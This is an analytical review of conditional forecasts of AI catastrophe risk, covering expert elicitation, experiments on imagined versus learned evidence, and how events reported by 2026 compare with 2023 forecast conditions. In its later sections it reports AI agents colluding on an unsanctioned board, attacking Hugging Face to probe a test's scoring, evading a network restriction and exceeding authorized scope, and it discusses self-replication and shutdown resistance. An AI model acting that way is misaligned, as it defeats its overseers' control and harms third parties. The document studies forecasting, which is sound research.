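Respondents to these surveys had to get from a test result to the probability of an epidemic in their heads. Researchers can instead write out the intermediate steps, as *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does with a simple model that combines historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of similar events. In one scenario, AI raises the share of people with science or engineering degrees who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helps them plan attacks. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report's estimate of 12,000 additional expected deaths a year implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

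Experts can also estimate a single step. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, imagined criminals attacking a large company through fraudulent emails. Their model has six components:

- the number of criminal groups
- the number of attempts per group
- the chance of getting into the company's systems
- the chance of successfully creating and deploying malware
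- the chance of then achieving the attack's objectives
- the damage from a successful attack

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The researchers chose the malware step because existing benchmarks measure related coding skills.

The researchers took five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Experts estimated the attackers' chance of success with an LLM, assuming a given task was the hardest the LLM could solve. The experts started from a baseline of 25% without an LLM, which came from professional forecasters in another study. They also assumed the attackers could get access to the model, so the estimates leave out any protection from restricted access.

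The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each task. Experts spent half of those 15 minutes reading and making a first estimate, five minutes discussing it in one of two groups, and the rest revising it. Seven people answered, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The table shows the final estimates of the five whose answers appear for every task.

| Fastest human solution to the hardest task | Group A | Group B |
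|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Murray and colleagues conclude from the combined estimates that the LLMs of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. An LLM that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The simple average of the five answers to the last task is 58%, and every answer differs from that average by at least 12 percentage points.

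The groups disagreed about what the puzzles measure. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks involve many connected problems and that few criminals know how to use an LLM well. Discussion probably strengthened the division. One member of Group A raised their estimate for the fourth task from 40% to 55% after seeing colleagues' first estimates of 55% and 60%. A member of Group B decided to give less weight to a puzzle's difficulty and more to whether it resembled a real network.

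A task that takes people longer isn't always more alarming either. On average, the experts rated the two-hour task no higher than the 42-minute one. One expert thought the two-hour task was more tedious than creative and lowered their estimate from 45% to 40%. Some participants felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty encouraged them to raise their estimate with each task. The question didn't specify how well the company defended itself, how long the attackers had, or whether the LLM could solve the task every time or only once.

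Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the inference gap. They suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may be about which measurements matter, and argue that more hacking puzzles won't reduce that uncertainty. They recommend more direct tests, such as comparing people's performance with and without an LLM, as Active Site did in its laboratory.

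*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the method to entire risk models, which often have tens of parameters. Experts estimate each parameter at five levels of benchmark performance, giving a best guess and a confidence interval. They complete the two rounds over a longer period instead of in one short workshop.

Researchers could divide a loss-of-control scenario in a similar way. If an evaluator found that a model can rent a server and install a copy of itself, experts might estimate the chance that such a copy would keep running for a month while the model's developer searched for it. They could then estimate the chances that it would acquire money, survive a coordinated shutdown attempt, and cause lasting harm. Each question would be narrower than asking how likely extinction is given the finding, and experts could say which step they disagreed about.

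But such a model couldn't start from the risk without AI, as the malware study did. Experts in that study had a baseline to adjust because criminals can write malware without an LLM. The equivalent baseline for loss of control of AI is zero, so experts would have to estimate each probability from tests and judgment alone.

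## Whether a hypothetical answer predicts a real change of mind

All of these studies depend on the assumption that people would change their estimates as much as they say they would. If someone says that a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 10% to 20%, their estimate should be 20% after they really learn of the finding. In symbols, the assumption is that the P(U|C) a person gives today equals the P(U) they will hold later if they learn that C happened and learn nothing else relevant.

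A perfectly consistent forecaster who learned an evaluation result and nothing else would adopt the probability they had given when the result was hypothetical. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people do this. Someone who answers in 2023 about a finding in 2030 will learn a great deal else in those seven years, so even a consistent forecaster could end up well above or below the stated figure, and would match it only on average.

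### Supposing compared with learning

Zhao, Crupi and colleagues ran three small experiments in *Updating* (2012) to test whether a hypothetical answer predicts a real change of mind. In the first, 40 Princeton undergraduates saw five decks of 20 cards. Each card had a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. The experimenter showed the cards too briefly for anyone to count them, and the student then drew one at random, face down. Twenty students saw half of their card, for example the duck, and estimated the chance that the square was green. The other twenty did not see their card and estimated the same chance supposing that it showed a duck.

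The average estimates were almost identical, at 50% for the students who learned and 49% for those who supposed. But the students who learned were typically off by 9 percentage points, compared with 16 for those who supposed. A repeat with 40 new students and different decks gave errors of 13 points for learning and 21 for supposing. With the cards, supposing made people less accurate without shifting their answers in a consistent direction.

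The third experiment asked about one-off events, as AI forecasts do. Sixty students considered swing states in the 1992 US presidential election. One group watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won a particular state, then estimated the chance that he had the same result in another. A second group only supposed the first result, and a third estimated the other state's result with no information. The averages were 64%, 53% and 51%. Learning the first result raised the average estimate by 13 points, while supposing it raised the average by 2 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

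The students who learned real results were again more accurate than those who only supposed them. Their average squared error was 0.18, against 0.25 for the other group. A person who answered 50% every time would also score 0.25. However, by the last of five rounds the first group had seen five real results and the other group none, so some of the first group's advantage may have come from earlier rounds. Each group also had only 20 people.

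Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who suppose something is true can't fully imagine believing it. For example, they ask whether you could say in advance what else you would believe if you learned that lions were roaming your neighborhood.

A larger experiment, though not a direct replication, found a similar effect. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, recruited people online in the UK and analyzed the answers of 450 who passed a comprehension check. A computer chose one of two bags with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held, and estimated the chance that the ball had come from each bag. One group saw the ball first, another answered for a single hypothetical color, and a third answered for both colors on the same screen. The table compares their answers with the correct ones. A weight of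 1 in the last column means that participants changed their estimates as much as the evidence warranted.

| What participants did | Average error, percentage points | Weight given to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the ball | 7.2 | 0.76 |
| Supposed one color | 11.2 | 0.63 |
| Supposed both colors | 9.6 | 0.70 |

If a ball is four times as likely to come from one bag as from the other, the correct answer is 80%. A weight of 0.76 gives about 74%, and a weight of 0.63 gives about 71%. People therefore underreacted to a ball they had seen, and underreacted more to one they had only imagined. The difference in weight between the first and third groups was not statistically significant. Only one of 38 academic economists surveyed beforehand expected people to do worse when they answered for both colors in advance.

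Answering for both colors removed most of the extra error when blue was as strong a sign of one bag as orange was of the other, but it didn't help when one color was much more informative. For example, if one bag is 95% blue and the other 30%, an orange ball favors the second bag by 14 to 1, but a blue ball favors the first by only about 3 to 1. Evaluation findings that a forecaster thinks unlikely are similarly lopsided, because their appearance would be much stronger evidence than their absence. Metaculus asks forecasters for both halves of a conditional pair, but this may do little to correct their answers on such findings. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for only one half, P(U|C), as in the treatment with the largest error.

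### Professional forecasts and AI forecasts

Evidence from economics is more reassuring. In *Evaluating the conditionality of judgmental forecasts*, Berge, Chang and Sinha (2019) examined the Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook forecasts and two surveys of professional forecasters. They tested whether forecasters who revised their expected interest rates also revised the rest of their forecasts appropriately, and found no strong evidence of systematic bias. However, these forecasters work with familiar quantities and see results every few months. The study also examined revisions they actually made, rather than statements made years ahead about how they would respond to something unprecedented.

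Accuracy seems to be less consistent when the condition is less routine. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, a review of forecasts conditional on the 2020 US election, found that forecasters did well on GDP and the stock market but were off by 4 percentage points on the share of people in work. Its author guesses that forecasters could extrapolate or copy market prices for the first two. Forecasters can't do either for AI-caused extinction.

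The laboratory tasks resemble AI forecasting only loosely. The students and online participants answered quickly, about things that didn't matter to them. The 2023 study's participants took much longer, and many had years of practice with probabilities. This should reduce careless mistakes, but may not help anyone imagine a finding that has never occurred. The 2023 participants also had a harder problem, because nobody knows how often evaluators would find self-copying models in futures that end in catastrophe, whereas people drawing balls from bags know exactly how likely each color is.

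Neither experiment followed a person from a hypothetical answer to the real event, so they don't show how large the effect would be for these forecasts. A skeptic who says they would move to 1% might actually move to 3%, or stay at 0.1%. The election and bag results suggest that stated changes are more often too small than too large, but the biology surveys weakly suggest the opposite. Experts had given an estimate of 1.5% if models met a certain condition, but after models met it, a later panel's estimate was far below that.

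### The event alone, or everything it reveals

Some apparent failures to predict a change of mind may occur because a conditional question can be read in two ways. Eva, Shear and Fitelson call these indicative and subjunctive supposition in *Four Approaches to Supposition*. "If an evaluator has reported a self-copying model" suggests the indicative reading, in which forecasters treat the report as evidence about the world. "If an evaluator were to report one" suggests the subjunctive reading, in which they consider only the report's own effects.

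An invented example shows how much this can matter. A forecaster sees a 30% chance of fast AI progress. Without a report, she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow. She thinks a report would prompt safeguards that cut each risk by a quarter, to 15% and 1.5%. She expects a report in 80% of the fast futures and 10% of the slow ones, so a report is 31% likely overall. She currently puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 6.2%.

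If she learns of a report, she should conclude that progress is probably fast, with a probability of 0.24/0.31, or 77%. Her estimate becomes

0.77 × 15% + 0.23 × 1.5% = 12%

If she considers only what the report would change, the chance of fast progress stays at 30%, and the answer is

0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 1.5% = 5.6%

From the same beliefs, she could honestly answer that the report nearly doubles the risk or that it slightly lowers it. Only the 12% predicts what she will believe after reading the report. The other figure estimates the report's own effect on the risk, which a policymaker might also want to know. Researchers can avoid the confusion by asking either "What would you believe after reading this report?" or "How would this report change the risk?"

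In the 2023 study, the question of whether respondents' own peers would change their minds about AI risk was highly informative for both groups, although a colleague's opinion can hardly cause a catastrophe. Respondents may be deferring to their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that they expect their peers to change their minds only if surprising new information appears. Respondents who reason this way are estimating how they would react to evidence they can't yet describe. Telling them later that their peers had changed their minds, without saying why, would not fairly test their answers.

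### Different events behind the same words

People can also interpret the same condition differently. Lawsen points out that when answering the shutdown question, skeptics may picture a technicality while worried people picture a serious escape.

Suppose an evaluator's finding could describe either a trivial case or an alarming one. A skeptic and a worried expert agree that the trivial case should not change anyone's estimate of loss-of-control risk, and that the alarming case should multiply it by five. The skeptic starts at 1% and thinks 95% of the ways to meet the criteria are trivial. The worried expert starts at 10% and thinks only 40% are.

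| | Skeptic | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate today | 1% | 10% |
| After a trivial case | 1% | 10% |
| After an alarming case | 5% | 50% |
| Answer to the survey question, P(U\|C) | 1.2% | 34% |

The survey would show a relative risk of 1.2 for the skeptic and 3.4 for the expert. These differ only because the two people expect different evidence, not because they would respond to it differently. Whichever case occurred, both would multiply their estimates by the same factor. If the alarming case occurs, the skeptic will move to 5%, four times the stated answer, without having been inconsistent.

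People can reasonably interpret the wording of a hypothetical result in light of what they already believe. Someone who thinks dangerous models are unlikely should suspect that a report of one rests on a loose definition. *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (2025) formalizes this kind of problem. In its example, a friend whose word may not be accurate says that a coin landed heads. The probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 4/5, but this includes the possibility that the coin landed heads and the friend's statement was no evidence of it. Similarly, a model might be dangerous even if the report about it rests on a technicality, so it is worth asking separately how likely the finding is to be sound and how dangerous the model is.

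Tighter criteria make a question harder to meet on a technicality, but each added detail also makes the exact event less likely. For example, an evaluator might have to show that a copy of the model kept running for 30 days on rented servers while a professional security team tried to remove it. This would rule out technicalities, but it would also exclude a model that survived for 29 days, or one that escaped in a way the question's writers hadn't considered.

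Alternatively, researchers could describe two or three cases in the style of a news report, and ask how likely each case is and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. In the example above, the answers would show that the two people disagree about today's risk and about how likely each case is, but agree on the factor by which each case should multiply an estimate. Describing cases this way might also help with the failure of imagination that Zhao and colleagues suspect. But a vivid description could persuade people of things the finding itself wouldn't establish.

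A more ambitious approach is to collect a person's whole model of the subject. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests starting with U and asking what would change the person's estimate of it, then what would change their estimate of each answer, until the answers form a network of linked questions. People can then put their own probabilities into each other's networks. This would help if, for example, one person treats two questions as signs of the same thing, such as competent institutions, while another treats them as separate.

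Working through the links can also change the original estimate. In the essay's example, someone who starts with P(U) at 10% considers a related event and finds that their two conditional estimates imply 13%. The essay's scoring method counts such inconsistencies as information instead of removing them. If the person ended up at 13% whether or not the event happened, the answer wouldn't change their estimate, but the formula would still give the question a value of 0.0020, almost half of Alice's score on the replication question. The score would then measure the benefit of thinking about the question rather than the benefit of learning the answer.

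Little evidence exists yet on how well such networks work. The essay describes a tournament at Manifest, a forecasting conference, where half the participants wrote questions and the other half judged them alongside some from a specially trained language model. The judges found the model's questions more informative on average, but the author calls the tournament very small, and it didn't test whether anyone's network predicted their later opinions.

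### Whether to worry in advance

If people underestimate how strongly a finding will affect them, their estimates today may be wrong too. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) argues that someone who already thinks a finding is likely, and who would be much more worried after seeing it, should be more worried now.

His example is GPT-6, then a distant prospect. A person is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". Thinking about this in the abstract, they put catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, or 18% overall. But if they would really be at 50% when faced with such a model, the average should be

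0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

The mistake could cost the person money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. Today the person would agree to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, because they expect to value it at $20 in that case. But if GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, they will value the ticket at $50 and have to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. These figures implied a risk of about 8% if such AI arrived. He realized that he expected to be far more frightened in that case than an 8% risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

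Consistent estimates can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other, because consistency requires only that the probability-weighted average of the possible future estimates equal the current one. In an example from *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023), someone who gives a candidate a 60% chance might think the next piece of news will probably be good and raise their estimate to 63%, but could be bad and lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%.

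Carlsmith gives a case closer to AI risk. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of death at 8%. They are also 80% confident that they will soon raise that estimate to 10%, after failing to see a sign saying that there is no waterfall. A person who considers advanced AI likely and catastrophe from it unlikely could be in this position, and reasonably expect to worry somewhat more in a few years. But a jump from 8% to 50% when no sign appears would need another explanation.

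By this argument, how much today's estimate should change depends on how likely the person thinks the finding is. A forecaster might put extinction at 0.25% and the chance that developers will have to shut down a power-seeking system at 38%, both close to the superforecasters' averages, and say that such a shutdown would raise the extinction estimate to 0.6%. If the shutdown would actually raise it to 5%, today's estimate should be about 1.9%, nearly eight times the original 0.25%.

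For autonomous replication, the same reasoning has a much smaller effect. Someone might put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the probability of the finding at 1%, and say that the finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 1%. If it would really raise that estimate to 10%, their estimate today should be about 0.19%. Carlsmith's argument therefore gives skeptics who would be surprised by the finding little reason to raise their estimates. It applies mainly to people who say they expect such results and aren't worried by them.

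It also requires people to trust their future reaction, which Carlsmith admits is a judgment call. Someone afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once the plane is in the air, but shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self because that person will have seen more. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues give this some support, since students who learned a fact were more accurate than those who supposed it. But those experiments used cards and old elections, which aren't frightening. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, found that people update very differently after good and bad news, apparently because of how the news makes them feel, so a frightening evaluation result might distort judgment as well as inform it.

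People can also react less strongly than they expected. Carlsmith notes that machines have done things that once sounded alarming, such as beating people at chess, and life went on as usual. He thinks a calmer reaction deserves as much trust as a fearful one, so someone who expects to find the next demonstration underwhelming should worry less now.

Consistency alone doesn't determine which number to change. The person in the GPT-6 example could raise their overall estimate to 42%, decide that a scary smart model is less likely than they thought, or decide that 50% would be an overreaction. Carlsmith's argument shows that at least one of these numbers must change, and he decides which by trusting the later reaction.

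Many people also don't have one stable estimate. Carlsmith reports that his own concern varies from day to day, perhaps because he can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once. A reader of the essay on LessWrong calculated that a consistent person whose estimate is 20% could give at most a 0.5% chance to it rising to 30% and falling back ten times. People whose estimates regularly swing like this aren't following the rule that the argument relies on, and their answer to a conditional question may depend on the day they are asked.

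Carlsmith also warns against keeping an old estimate just to look consistent. If someone said 0.1% last year and now believes 10%, the earlier number may have been careless, and he recommends saying "oops" and moving on. This makes it hard for researchers to interpret a later estimate that is far from the forecaster's stated P(U|C). The forecaster may have failed to imagine the finding, learned something else in the meantime, or thought properly about the question for the first time.

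## Forecasts after such findings began to arrive

By October 2026, evaluators and AI companies had reported several findings close to those participants had only imagined in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that success on tests related to self-replication in controlled settings rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

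METR investigated the July attack and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The agents were communicating and may have influenced one another, so 700 out of 1,200 does not imply a 58% chance that an agent misbehaves.

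### Three conditions against the record

The table compares these events with three of the conditions written in 2023. The verdicts are informal readings of the criteria.

| Condition and clause | Closest evidence by October 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Replication: workable plans for copying itself | High success on AISI's controlled tests | Plausible |
| Replication: obtaining resources independently | Agents broke into an outside company | Disputed |
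| Replication: resisting shutdown outside a controlled environment | No such finding reported | Unmet |
| Deception: an official inquiry reports possible deception | OpenAI's inquiry into the July attack | Unclear |
| Deception: $10,000 of damage, and a panel finds concealment | The July attack, but apparently no panel | Unmet |
| Deception: a top lab reports deceptive behavior | A lab's own safety report | Probably met |
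| Power-seeking: a costly system autonomously shows a listed behavior | The July attack | Probably met |
| Power-seeking: its developer then tries to disable it | Containment in July, pauses afterwards | Disputed |

Only a conclusion that leading models have all three abilities would settle the replication question. The question's panel would have to decide whether AISI counts as a project similar to METR. AISI's results could not settle the ten-minute version, which named only METR.

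High success rates on separate tests also don't mean that a model can copy itself from start to finish. Suppose copying takes five steps, and a model succeeds at each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete all five in about 8% of attempts. But the first clause requires only a detailed and executable plan, so a model could satisfy it well before it could replicate reliably.

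The July attack is better evidence for the second clause, because agents gained unauthorized access to real systems. But the clause concerns the resources models need to run and copy themselves, and agents can break into a company without being able to keep a copy of their model running there. For the same reason, the attack would not by itself satisfy the platform question about an AI escaping containment by 2029, which McCaslin and colleagues included in their comparison. That question requires an AI to be running on a second server, with strong evidence that no human deliberately copied it there.

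The third clause has the least support. The attack took place on July 11–13, and OpenAI established on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, then moved to contain them. The week's delay suggests that developers can be slow to notice what their systems are doing, but it doesn't show that the agents could have resisted containment.

The deception question is easier to satisfy, since any one of its three routes is enough. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, from August 2025, described a small share of the model's answers as deceptive, and the third route requires little more than that. The other two routes are closer to the damaging incident the question was meant to capture. OpenAI's inquiry into the July attack could satisfy the first route if it reported that the agents had, or may have, deceived their developers. The criteria count even passive concealment as deception, so secret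 messages between supposedly isolated agents might qualify. METR's opinion would not be enough for this route, because METR is not the company, a government or a regulator.

For the second route, the attack probably caused more than $10,000 of damage, including the cost of investigating it. But a panel of experts would also have to conclude that the system had hidden its plan from human observers or deceived them about it. A forecaster who had pictured this kind of event in 2023 would learn little from hearing that the question had resolved "yes" because of a lab's safety report.

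The power-seeking condition has two versions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a 2030 deadline and a minimum development cost of $10 million, and the median probabilities were 5% among skeptics and 30% among the concerned. McCaslin and colleagues later set the deadline at 2050 and the minimum cost at $5 million. OpenAI's leading models almost certainly exceed both cost thresholds. For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues cite an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system, in 2017.

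Hacking is one of the listed behaviors. The July agents' test involved hacking, but they attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. It is less clear whether OpenAI then tried to "disable or destroy" the system, because stopping a group of agents is different from disabling the model that runs them, which can be started again the next day.

OpenAI's actions in September make a stronger case. According to the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction on September 20. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites during the summer. Either behavior might be on the list. But the pause was meant to be temporary, and OpenAI planned to resume training when it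 was confident that it had additional safeguards, so a strict judge could say that it had suspended its systems without disabling them. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is even weaker evidence, because a company can withhold a model from the public and keep using it internally.

None of these conditions seems to have been officially resolved. The Metaculus question *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* was still taking forecasts in October 2024, and both research teams expected to examine their results from 2030. Even a positive ruling on power-seeking would not have alarmed the skeptics much, since their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 0.20% if the event happened by 2030 and 0.12% if it didn't.

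### Two superforecasters who raised their estimates

Few researchers have asked the same people about catastrophe more than once. McCaslin and colleagues surveyed seven superforecasters in July 2023 and again between February and May 2024. One raised their estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another raised theirs from 1% to 4.2%. The other five did not change their estimates.

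Both revisions were roughly fourfold, but they came long before the incidents of 2026. McCaslin and colleagues say that events in the intervening months, or the effort of working through so many combinations of events, may have caused the revisions. The five unchanged answers are also ambiguous, because each respondent received a document showing their earlier estimates and could easily keep the old number without working it out again.

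The rise in the group averages from 0.25% to 0.94% exaggerates the change. The two revisions add only 3.5 percentage points in total, or half a point averaged over seven people. Given the 2023 average, a simple average in 2024 would have been at most about 0.8%. The rest of the increase probably comes from the method, because the researchers averaged the scenarios' probabilities and the risks within them separately before combining them.

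### Revisions during the 2023 study

Rosenberg and colleagues recorded participants' reasons for changing their estimates over eight weeks. One concerned participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because greater public awareness had made coordination or a slowdown more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. A third, who had not previously included regulation in the forecast, went from 21% to 18%.

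These changes are hard to reconcile with the concerned group's conditional forecasts about policy. The group's median estimate would be 21% whether or not the United States required testing of AI systems before deployment. It would be 20% if at least four of twelve proposed US policies were in effect by 2030, and 23% otherwise. Rosenberg and colleagues point out the apparent inconsistency between the small changes participants expected and the substantial ones some of them made.

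The comparison is still loose, because participants may have taken early public concern as evidence of how governments would behave over many years, but might not have seen a particular testing law that way. Concern can also be a bad sign, since by 2030 a high level of it might mean that something had gone badly wrong. The concerned group's median forecast was 25% if at least 15% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem in a 2030 poll, and about 21% if fewer did.

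Some of the skeptics' revisions had even less to do with new findings. One skeptic lowered an estimate from 1.5% to 1% to match calculations for another question. Another doubled an estimate because most people's were higher, citing "Wisdom of the crowds", but still finished below where they had started. A third corrected a typing error, which made them appear to have become far more worried. One participant who went from 3% to 2% had first raised their estimate after a discussion of why AI systems with different goals might all seek power, then lowered it after deciding that regulation might slow the technology down.

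Estimates can also change because people spend longer on a question. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe if two escalating AI disasters happened was 37% in the ten-minute version of the question and 17% in the one-hour version, where individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Both versions used the same thresholds for deaths and damage, although the longer one added some clarifications. If researchers had asked the shorter version before a real disaster and the longer one after it, they might have concluded that the disaster had reassured people.

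### Who was right about the short term

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The 2022 tournament covered several kinds of disaster, however, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of who understood AI better.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Under a base-10 logarithmic score, the experts' forecast beats the superforecasters' by 0.57.

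The tournament's median forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. If humanity survives the century, the superforecasters will score better by about 0.012. The gap on the mathematics question is nearly fifty times as large, which makes short-term questions attractive for deciding whom to trust. But accuracy about mathematics competitions may be weak evidence of good judgment about extinction. The 2023 skeptics already thought that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, and still gave catastrophe a very low probability.

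Rosenberg and colleagues expect the same difficulty in 2030. By then they will know which side made better forecasts about AI in the 2020s, but they leave open how much that should increase trust in that side's estimate for 2100.

### Earlier AI is not the same as riskier AI

More recent surveys are mostly about when powerful AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a demanding definition of AGI, a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

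The assumption makes these dates earlier. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and an even chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, sees only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Without the assumption, this person would put the even-chance date later than 2050. The Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so these dates may move earlier as the panel updates its forecasts.

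Expecting AGI sooner can raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, even if their view of how dangerous AGI is hasn't changed. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2080 at 50%, and the chance that AGI arriving by 2080 causes a catastrophe before 2100 at 2%. That contributes 1 percentage point to the overall risk. If the chance of AGI by 2080 rises to 75%, the contribution rises to 1.5 points. If the forecaster also decides that evaluators have become better at catching dangerous systems, and cuts the 2% to 1%, the contribution falls to 0.75 points, which is lower than it was before the timeline shortened.

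The closest thing to a repeated public measure of catastrophe risk is the median Metaculus forecast of the probability that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000. It rose from 1% in January 2025 to 2% in late October, but more people had answered by then and the later figure gave recent forecasts more weight, so the median could have doubled without anyone changing their mind. Both figures predate the events of 2026, so they can't show how forecasters reacted to them.

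### Why a change can't be credited to one finding

Even a large change in the same people's estimates between early and late 2026 would be difficult to interpret, because within a few months they would have learned about the July attack, OpenAI's pauses and the decision to withhold a model. The effects of these events might also cancel out. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of one to nine. News of an attack doubles the odds, raising the estimate to about 18%. News that companies are slowing down then halves the odds, returning the estimate to 10%. A researcher who asked only before the first event and after the second would find no change and might wrongly conclude that neither had mattered.

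A small change could also mean that the person had expected the news. Researchers need that person's earlier P(C) to tell this apart from indifference. They also need to know what the person thinks happened, since one respondent might see the July attack as an attempt to gain power and another might see it as a badly designed test.

Questioning the same people often would separate some of these explanations. In an invented example, a skeptic in 2023 puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and says that a finding of autonomous replication would raise it to 1%. Years later, an evaluator reports the finding, and the skeptic's estimate is 1.8%. From these answers alone, the skeptic seems to have underestimated the effect of the finding by almost half, as one might expect from the experiments on supposing and learning.

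Suppose researchers had also asked the skeptic in the month before the report. By then the skeptic's estimate had risen to 0.5% for other reasons, and the skeptic expected the finding to raise it to 2%. The 1.8% is close to that prediction. The 2023 answer was too low because the skeptic learned other things in the following years, and the finding itself had about the expected effect.

Researchers could also repeat the questions when there is no important news, to measure how much people's answers vary anyway. If a forecaster's estimate regularly moves between 0.3% and 0.6%, a move from 0.4% to 0.6% after an evaluation is very weak evidence that the evaluation changed their view. With answers from many people to many questions, researchers could also check whether estimates drift in one direction, which would suggest that people are failing to anticipate what they will later believe.

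To isolate the effect of one report, researchers would need people who had not yet seen it. They could show the report to a randomly chosen half of a panel and ask everyone for an estimate the same day, before the news spreads. The difference between the two halves would estimate the report's immediate effect, but not the effects of any later public or political response.

McCaslin and colleagues propose surveying their participants again once the 2030 questions resolve and comparing the new estimates with those the conditional trees predicted. This would at least follow the same people. But the first survey was in 2023, and a single follow-up seven years later could not separate the effect of how any one question resolved from the effects of everything else that had happened in AI since.
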